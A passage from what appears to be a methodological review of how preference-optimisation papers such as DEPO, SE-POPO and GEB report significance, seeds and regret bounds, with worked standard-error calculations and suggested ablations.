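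Two policies tested on the same prompts usually find many of the same prompts hard. Subtracting their scores prompt by prompt removes this shared variation. If the scores have a correlation of c, the standard error of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2c · SE_A · SE_B)

A correlation of 0.5 lowers the standard error of the difference from 2.4 points to 1.7, and a correlation of 0.8 lowers it to 1.1. Wang found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error is about the same as one model's own, which here would be 1.7. That finding comes from tests with right and wrong answers, such as SWE-bench and MATH500, so for judged win rates an experimenter should calculate the paired standard error from the saved scores.

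AlpacaEval 2.0 averages the judge's probabilities, which vary less than plain wins and losses with the same average. If the standard deviation is 0.40 instead of 0.49, the standard error of one score falls from 1.7 to 1.4 points. Length control changes the standard error again, because the corrected score depends on regression coefficients that are themselves estimated with error. An experimenter can estimate the new standard error by resampling the prompts, refitting the regression each time and taking the standard deviation of the corrected scores.

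Standard errors on MT-Bench need another adjustment because the grades for a question and its follow-up are not independent. If the two grades have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 22 percent larger than the simple formula gives. Miller found a threefold increase in the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library that calculates paired and clustered standard errors.

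Sampling several responses per prompt also reduces the variance. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, two responses per prompt reduce it by a third and four reduce it by half. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of the responses, but in the same example it triples the variance between prompts, so the total variance is the same as with one sampled response.

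### What the DEPO results support

DEPO, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose, adds a bonus to DPO for pairs of responses unlike those already labelled. They compared it with DPO, XPO and SE-POPO, which they call POPO. The scores after three rounds are:

| Algorithm | Win rate, held-out prompts | Average reward, held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 ± 0.66 | −2.36 ± 0.13 | 36.14 ± 0.57 | 8.29 ± 0.34 |
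| XPO | 72.9 ± 0.57 | −2.11 ± 0.34 | 38.23 ± 0.68 | 8.21 ± 0.41 |
| POPO | 73.2 ± 0.54 | −2.02 ± 0.16 | 40.13 ± 0.71 | 8.38 ± 0.38 |
| DEPO | 74.1 ± 0.53 | −1.94 ± 0.28 | 41.56 ± 0.60 | 8.45 ± 0.36 |

Zhang and colleagues don't explain what the ± denotes or how many times they trained each model. The ± doesn't look like a standard error over questions, which should be about 0.4 points on MMLU (about 14,000 questions) and 2.2 points on GPQA (448 questions). The ± values in the paper average 0.46 on MMLU and 0.57 on GPQA.

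The ± is probably not the spread over retrained baselines either. For DPO, XPO and POPO, the paper reports 24 win rates and average rewards from the first two rounds, and all 24 match those of Chen and colleagues to within rounding. If the baselines had been retrained and their win rates varied by half a point, the figures would be unlikely to match so closely.

The next table shows DEPO's lead over POPO divided by the lead's standard error, under three interpretations of the ±. The second column gives the ratio needed for significance at the 5 percent level.

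| Meaning of ± | Ratio needed | Win rate (lead 0.9) | Average reward (lead 0.08) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (lead 1.43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of three runs | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Standard deviation of five runs | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 3.4 |

The leads in win rate and on AlpacaEval are significant only if the ± is the standard deviation of about five runs, and the lead in average reward isn't significant under any of these readings. Even with five runs, the ± wouldn't include the variation between prompts. A lead of 1.43 points on 805 prompts is a net gain of about 12 wins. If each prompt is scored as a win or a loss, that gain would be significant only if the two policies' results differed on fewer than about 35 prompts.

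DEPO's 5.4-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval is stronger evidence. The lead is 2.2 times the unpaired standard error of 2.4, or 3.1 times the standard error if pairing reduces it to 1.7. This supports the claim that the trained DEPO model scores higher on AlpacaEval than the trained DPO model, but not the claim that DEPO would lead again if both models were retrained.

Zhang and colleagues report an average reward of 0.66 for DEPO with its default settings on the AlpacaEval prompts in their main table, but 0.21 in a comparison of samplers that appears to use the same prompts. They don't explain the difference, which may show how much results can change when an experiment is repeated. It is more than seven times DEPO's lead of 0.06 over POPO on those prompts.

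### Checkpoints, tuning and the choice of benchmark

Standard errors don't correct for the upward bias that comes from choosing the best of several results. The bias is smaller for neighbouring checkpoints of one run, because their errors are correlated.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) avoids this bias by choosing checkpoints on separate validation data. Another option is to average the results of several checkpoints. Wang did this with five consecutive checkpoints when comparing two training runs on 500 SWE-bench tasks, which raised the ratio of the lead to its standard error from 1.7 to 3.5. This made the comparison of those two runs more precise but gave no information about other runs.

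Tuning one algorithm more than another creates the same bias. Zhang and colleagues report held-out win rates of 72.2, 73.5, 74.1 and 72.4 for DEPO with four exploration weights, and they use the 74.1 in their main table. Their theorem uses the same weight, so they may have fixed it in advance, but they don't say so. With two of the other weights, DEPO scores below DPO, and the 1.9-point range across the four weights is twice DEPO's lead over POPO.

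To compare algorithms fairly, an experimenter gives each one the same number of tuning trials and chooses its settings on prompts not used in the final comparison. The experimenter then does new training runs with the chosen settings, because the best trial's score was probably partly due to luck.

Testing on more benchmarks makes a false positive more likely. If two algorithms are equally good, ten independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 40 percent chance of showing at least one significant difference. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, two variants beat DPO by 4.1 and 3.9 points, with p-values of 0.013 and 0.019. Neither lead was significant after correcting for the number of variants, which lowered the threshold to 0.0026. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared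 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both a comparison paired by question and such a correction.

DEPO has the highest third-round score in nine of the ten columns of its main table. The same trained policies produced every column, so the nine results are not independent, and one lucky run could raise several scores at once. If researchers name one main measure before the experiment, they don't have to choose among the columns afterwards.

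### A paired bootstrap over training runs and prompts

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. Sellam and colleagues adapt it to experiments with several training runs, and their method works as follows for two algorithms:

1. Train each algorithm with S seeds, repeating every round of training.
2. Score every policy on the same n prompts, and average the score for each prompt over its responses and verdicts.
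3. For each seed and prompt, subtract the second algorithm's score from the first's. The average of these differences is the measured lead.
4. Draw S seeds at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Draw n prompts in the same way.
5. Average the differences for the drawn seeds and prompts, using the same drawn prompts for every seed.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the averages is the confidence interval for the lead.

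If each training run had its own test set, prompts would be nested in runs, and step 4 would draw them separately for each run. When all policies answer the same prompts, separate draws would treat 805 prompts tested in five runs as 4,025 different prompts, making the interval too narrow.

Step 3 also pairs the runs, which makes sense if both runs in a pair share something that affects their scores, such as a starting checkpoint. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* compares each of its five DPO models with the supervised model from the same seed. If two runs share only a seed number, step 4 should draw seeds separately for each algorithm.

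With very few seeds, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. Suppose three pairs of runs give leads of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.6 points. Resampling the seeds alone cannot give an average below 0.6, so the lead looks certain. A t-test, which allows for the small number of runs, gives an interval from −0.6 to 3.0. The t-test interval covers only the variation between runs on these prompts, so the experimenter should report it alongside the bootstrap interval.

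### How many seeds papers use

Chen and colleagues report a single value for each score, without an error estimate. Liu and colleagues ran each strategy three times, which Wolf and colleagues say is the number of runs commonly reported. Wolf and colleagues used eight runs, except in one configuration, where they had only enough computing power for four.

The table shows the smallest lead that an unpaired t-test detects 80 percent of the time, if the variation between prompts is negligible.

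| Runs per algorithm | Smallest lead, in standard deviations between runs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.9 |

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* claims that a t-test with five seeds can detect a lead of 0.8 standard deviations 80 percent of the time. With five seeds, the test would actually detect a lead of that size only about 20 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent would take 26 runs per algorithm.

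Three runs can be enough to detect a large effect. *QLPO* (2026) compares a method for shortening responses with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, over three seeds. On a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 69.0 percent for QLPO and 68.7 for GRPO, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5, so the difference in accuracy could be noise. Average response length fell from 9,256 to 6,753 tokens, a reduction of about 3.2 times its standard error, which is significant even with three runs per method.

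## Testing whether a better score supports a proved regret bound

If one algorithm still scores higher than another when training is repeated, that shows it works better, but not that it does so for the reason given in its theorem. Many papers prove a regret bound for one version of an algorithm and test a simpler version. Even when both versions are the same, a score tests the bound only if some possible scores would be inconsistent with it.

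### What the theorem covers and what the experiment ran

The version of SE-POPO that Chen and colleagues tested differs from the one they analysed in nearly every part:

| Component | Analysed version | Tested version |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration bonus | Compares the policy's responses with the sampler's | Uses only the sampler's responses |
| Second response in each pair | From a sampler that stays fixed for T rounds | From the current policy |
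| Reference policy | Fixed | Replaced after every round |
| Data for each update | All labels from the current stage | The latest batch |
| Bonus weight | Set by a formula | Tuned in round 1, halved in round 2, zero in round 3 |
| KL penalty β | Shrinks faster than 1/√T | 0.1 |
| Rounds | About R_max stages of T rounds, one pair per round | Three rounds, one large batch each |
| Delivered policy | Mixture of all T policies from the last stage | The last policy |

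The change of sampler matters most, because the staged sampler removes the exponential dependence on the reward range. In the experiment, SE-POPO, DPO and XPO all drew both responses from the current policy and differed only in the bonus, so the comparison doesn't test the sampler. In the third round, where the bonus weight is zero, SE-POPO trains exactly as DPO does, but from a different starting model.

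It matters which policy is delivered, because the theorem bounds the average regret over the rounds, and the last policy can have much higher regret than that average.

The condition on β describes how β changes as T grows, so no single run can satisfy it. For scale, 1/√T is 0.004 for 60,000 rounds, and the tested β is about 25 times that.

The guarantee for the full algorithm is also loose at the scale of an experiment. The number of labels needed for a reward regret of ε grows like d · R_max⁷ · log|R| / ε², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. With R_max = 10 and ε = 1, the factor R_max⁷/ε² alone is 10 million.

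### The justification for the simplified bonus

The analysed bonus is the win rate over the sampler that the policy's own implied rewards predict:

E[σ(β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)))], with y from π and y′ from the sampler

Computing its gradient requires new responses from π throughout training, which Chen and colleagues found extremely slow with the software and hardware they had. Reweighting the sampler's responses to stand in for new ones gave very poor results. They therefore dropped the first term:

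E[σ(−β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)))]

They then prove that the two bonuses differ by at most β/2 times the KL divergence between the reference policy and the policy that always gives the response with the highest fitted reward. If β shrinks fast enough, the regret bound keeps its form.

This justifies the simplification as β approaches zero, but not at β = 0.1. If the reference policy gives the best response a log-probability of −200, the divergence is 200 and the proved bound on the difference is 10. Both bonuses lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1 and the bound is uninformative. β would have to be 0.0005 to reduce the bound to 0.05.

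The simplification may also have changed what the policy learned. Chen and colleagues suspect that the dropped term would have counteracted the bonus's tendency to lengthen responses.

### DEPO's bound and its practical bonus

Zhang and colleagues prove a preference-regret bound for DEPO that depends on how well past pairs cover a space of response features. Write ψ for the difference between the feature vectors of two responses, and V_t for the sum of ψψᵀ over past pairs plus a small constant matrix. The bonus contains a confidence radius:

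b_t = width · √(ψᵀ V_t⁻¹ ψ)

The radius is large for pairs unlike those already labelled. The proof assumes that every round adds, on average, at least γ to V_t in every direction. The square root then shrinks like 1/√(γt), and its sum over T rounds grows like √(T/γ).

The assumption becomes harder to satisfy as training succeeds, because ψ is close to zero when the policy and the sampler both concentrate on similar good responses. The width also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the reward scale, from about 150 at a scale of 5 to about 22,000 at a scale of 10.

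The practical version replaces the width with a constant divided by the median radius. This keeps the typical bonus the same size in every round, whereas the square root in the analysis shrinks as data accumulate. It also drops the new responses from π and adds the radius inside σ for stored pairs. Training can't change a stored pair's radius, so the radius affects training only through the slope of σ. When the policy still equals the reference policy, that slope is 0.25 at a radius of 0 and 0.10 at a radius of 2. Uncertain pairs therefore have less effect on the policy at first, which is the opposite of the stated aim. The printed formula also raises the probability of the sampler's response, although dropping the first term from the analysed bonus would lower it. The formula may contain a misprint.

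### What a test of the rate needs

If a √T bound is tight, four times as many queries double the cumulative regret and halve the average. Other rates give different ratios, shown here for a run that starts at 1,000 queries:

| Growth of cumulative regret | Cumulative, 4 times the queries | Cumulative, 16 times the queries | Average, 4 times the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| log T | × 1.2 | × 1.4 | × 0.30 |
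| √T | × 2 | × 4 | × 0.50 |
| T^(2/3) | × 2.5 | × 6.3 | × 0.63 |
| T | × 4 | × 16 | × 1 |

Measuring these ratios requires a known optimum, horizons that differ by a factor of 100 or so, and repeated runs at each horizon. If the theory sets the bonus weight and β based on T, each horizon needs separate runs.

Three rounds are too few to show how fast regret shrinks. If average reward rises by 0.293 in the second round and by 0.130 in the third, the gains exactly fit both a regret of 1/√t and a regret that shrinks by 56 percent per round. The first leaves a regret of 0.58 after the third round, and the second leaves 0.10. SE-POPO's average reward on held-out prompts rose by 1.17 and then 1.12, without the slowdown that either curve would produce. This doesn't contradict the bound, which allows any regret below its limit.

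Upper bounds on regret don't predict which of two algorithms will do better. An algorithm with a bound of 100√T may have an actual regret of 3√T, while a rival with a bound of 10√T has an actual regret of 5√T. Predicting the order also requires a lower bound on the rival's regret.

SE-POPO's main theoretical advantage concerns the reward range, so a direct test would vary R_max and count the labels needed to reach a given regret. The test would need large values of R_max, because exp(R_max) and R_max⁷ are hard to tell apart at smaller ones. Doubling R_max from 5 to 10 multiplies exp(R_max) by about 148 and R_max⁷ by 128. Doubling it again to 20 multiplies exp(R_max) by about 22,000 and R_max⁷ by 128.

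### When an exploration bonus reduces to a constant

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind earlier bonuses fails to produce optimism, the principle of favouring options whose value is uncertain. In that theory, the learner fits a reward to the labels and adds a bonus for rewards that allow a high KL-regularized value. The highest value a reward r allows is β log E[exp(r/β)], averaged over the reference policy. DPO writes r as β log(π/π_ref), which turns the bonus into

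β log E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = β log(sum of π(y|x) over all y) = β log 1 = 0

The bonus is the same for every policy, so it can't encourage exploration. With several other divergences in place of KL, the bonus provably pulls the policy back towards the reference policy.

The derivation is correct for this formula, but earlier methods use a modified one. Because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary, a learner can raise the bonus by adding the same amount to every response's reward. VPO, another DPO variant with a bonus, prevents this by subtracting the average reward of a fixed calibration policy. The bonus then equals −β times the average of log(π/π_ref) under the calibration policy, which does depend on π. Li and colleagues concede that such changes make earlier implementations work, but object that the changes don't extend beyond KL divergence.

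Their alternative, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), encourages responses more strongly when they are rare under the reference policy. They prove that GEB satisfies this condition but don't prove a regret bound. Rarity is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because a response that was rare at the start may have received many labels since.

The paper tests the argument with a baseline designed to fail, the Failed Exploratory Bonus (FEB), which leaves out the earlier methods' changes. The table gives win rates against the base model after three rounds, under KL divergence.

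| Algorithm | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| FEB | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| GEB, three variants | 79.71–81.00 | 74.34–74.98 |

FEB's scores match DPO's to the last digit because the two losses are identical, so the match adds no independent evidence. SELM and XPO each beat DPO on one model and lose to it on the other.

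Li and colleagues repeated the comparison of DPO and GEB five times. Under KL divergence, the best GEB variant led DPO by 3.1 points on Mistral and 1.7 on Llama 3. Across both models and three divergences, 13 of 18 comparisons had p-values below 0.05. Only the smallest, 0.003, comes close to 0.0028, the threshold after correcting for 18 tests.

Two other experiments test exploration more directly. In a bandit with 1,000 options, where the best one was rarely sampled at first, DPO settled on a worse option, while all three GEB variants found the best. Li and colleagues also trained models on math problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. Given 16 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, models trained with DPO solved 23 percent of the problems at least once, and those trained with GEB solved 28 to 29 percent.

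GEB's framework also includes SE-POPO's simplified bonus as a special case. Chen and colleagues derive that bonus from preference regret, and Li and colleagues derive it from optimism. A good score for SE-POPO therefore supports both explanations equally.

### Linear regret from optimistic exploration

Li and Yan provide lower limits on regret. Besides their example with two rare good responses, they construct one for VPO with three responses and no prompt. Response a₀ has a reward of 1, while a₁ and a₂ have a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and the calibration policy favours a₀. VPO can then fail as follows:

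1. In the first round, neither of the two sampled responses is a₀. This happens with probability 4/9.
2. The label says nothing about how a₁ and a₂ compare with a₀. The optimistic learner therefore scores both as far above a₀ as its reward range, r_max, allows.
3. The next policy gives a₀ a probability of at most exp(−r_max/β), so it will probably miss a₀ again.

Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 4/(9e) (about 16 percent), KL-regularized regret stays at least 1/2 from the second round to round exp(r_max/β)/2. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. The result is compatible with a √T upper bound that has a very large constant, such as e¹⁰√T, which exceeds T until about 485 million rounds.

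In Li and colleagues' experiments, VPO scored about the same as DPO on Mistral and 1.5 points lower on Llama 3. Both results are far from the failure in the construction. A language model can generalize from one response to another, which the bandit rules out. The implemented VPO also uses rejected responses in place of the calibration policy. The lower bound shows only that the method can fail badly.

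Li and Yan propose comparing responses from two successive policies and prove that regret then grows at most like T^((β+1)/(β+2)). At β = 0.1, the exponent is 0.524, and over a hundredfold increase in T this growth differs from that of √T by only 12 percent, a difference that few experiments could detect.

### Bounded regret without exploration

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that the cumulative regret of greedy training can stay below a constant however long training lasts. Greedy training maximizes the current reward estimate minus a KL penalty, with no exploration bonus.

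The result uses temperature-zero regret, which is the true reward of the best response minus that of the response with the highest estimated reward. Kang chose this criterion because many applications use a reward model only to select the best response. Low KL-regularized regret also requires the right probabilities for the other responses. The best earlier bound on KL-regularized regret for greedy training grows like log T.

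The proof assumes that the best response to every prompt beats all others by at least a fixed margin. Regret is then either zero or above some minimum, and the chance of picking a wrong response falls exponentially with the number of labels. These chances add up to a finite total.

The criterion doesn't count the random responses the policy generates to collect labels, so it doesn't measure what users lose during training. The constant can also be enormous. For pairwise labels, it contains a factor of exp(8B/β), where B limits the size of the reward. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is above 10³⁴.

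Kang also tests a rate, in a simulation with six possible responses and a known reward function. Over 200 repetitions with up to 1,000 labels from the reference policy, exponential decay fitted the average regret better than decay proportional to 1/n (R² of 0.875 against 0.656). But the exponential curve has two free parameters and the 1/n curve has one, so a fairer comparison would use n^(−b), with b also fitted. Kang also searched through 47 random problems to find one with a large enough margin. Even so, this simulation comes much closer to testing a rate than an experiment with three rounds on a language model.

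### Bounds as guides to design

A theorist can reasonably reply that bounds guide algorithm design and don't need literal confirmation. The analysis of SE-POPO identified comparisons with a weak opponent as uninformative, and DPO did learn more when both responses came from the current policy. Li and Yan's construction also reveals a sampling problem that average scores would not show.

But if the defence is that the theory contributed an idea, the experiment should test that idea. A higher overall score is weak evidence for it when the tested algorithm also differs in other ways from the algorithms it is compared with. Papers that rely on this defence should say that their experiments support a design choice, not that they confirm the bound.

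### Ablations that isolate exploration

An exploration bonus changes the training loss directly, and it also changes which responses the next round collects. Only the second effect is exploration. In the first round, SE-POPO and DPO train on pairs from the same initial model, so SE-POPO can't yet have better data. After that round, SE-POPO's win rate on AlpacaEval prompts was 1.9 points higher than DPO's, and its responses were 9 percent longer. Unless the lead was chance, it came from the bonus's direct effect on the loss.

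Swapping data between the algorithms separates the effect of the data from the effect of the loss. The experimenter saves the pairs that each algorithm collects, then trains a new policy from the same starting model for each combination of data and loss. The win rates below are invented to show the two extreme outcomes.

| Pairs collected by | Loss | If only the data help | If only the loss helps |
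|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | DPO | 70 | 70 |
| DPO | DPO with bonus | 70 | 73 |
| Exploring algorithm | DPO | 73 | 70 |
| Exploring algorithm | DPO with bonus | 73 | 73 |

Other ablations rule out specific alternatives:

- **Equal length.** Add a length penalty to each algorithm and tune it until their responses have the same average length. A lead that disappears probably came from length.
- **Equal KL divergence.** Save policies throughout training and compare those equally far from the initial model. If DPO earns a reward of 1.3 at a divergence of 30 and the exploring algorithm earns the same there, the bonus has only moved the policy further. The divergence must be from the initial model, because the reference policy changes every round. This test can be too strict for reward regret, since finding rare responses may require moving further.
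- **Equal bonus strength.** At the start of the first round, SE-POPO's bonus lowers the log-probability of a response with a force of 0.1 · β/4 = 0.0025, while XPO's force is 0.001. Running XPO with a weight of 0.0025 would show whether SE-POPO's lead comes from its formula or from a stronger push.
- **Choice of responses.** Li and colleagues apply their bonus only to rejected responses, which DPO already makes less likely. When they applied one variant to all responses, its lead over DPO on Mistral fell from 2.6 points to 1.4.

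The smallest eigenvalue of the average ψψᵀ over the labelled pairs measures coverage directly and estimates DEPO's γ. If it falls, some direction is receiving little new data. Li and colleagues instead show that GEB's responses have lower log-probabilities under the reference policy. Longer responses also have lower log-probabilities, so the comparison should be between responses of equal length.

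The most relevant measure is how often training finds good responses that the initial model rarely gives. When answers can be checked, an experimenter can select problems that the initial model almost never solves and count how many have at least one correct response among the labelled pairs. If exploration explains a method's lead over DPO, this count should rise faster for that method, and its later gains should be concentrated on the same problems.
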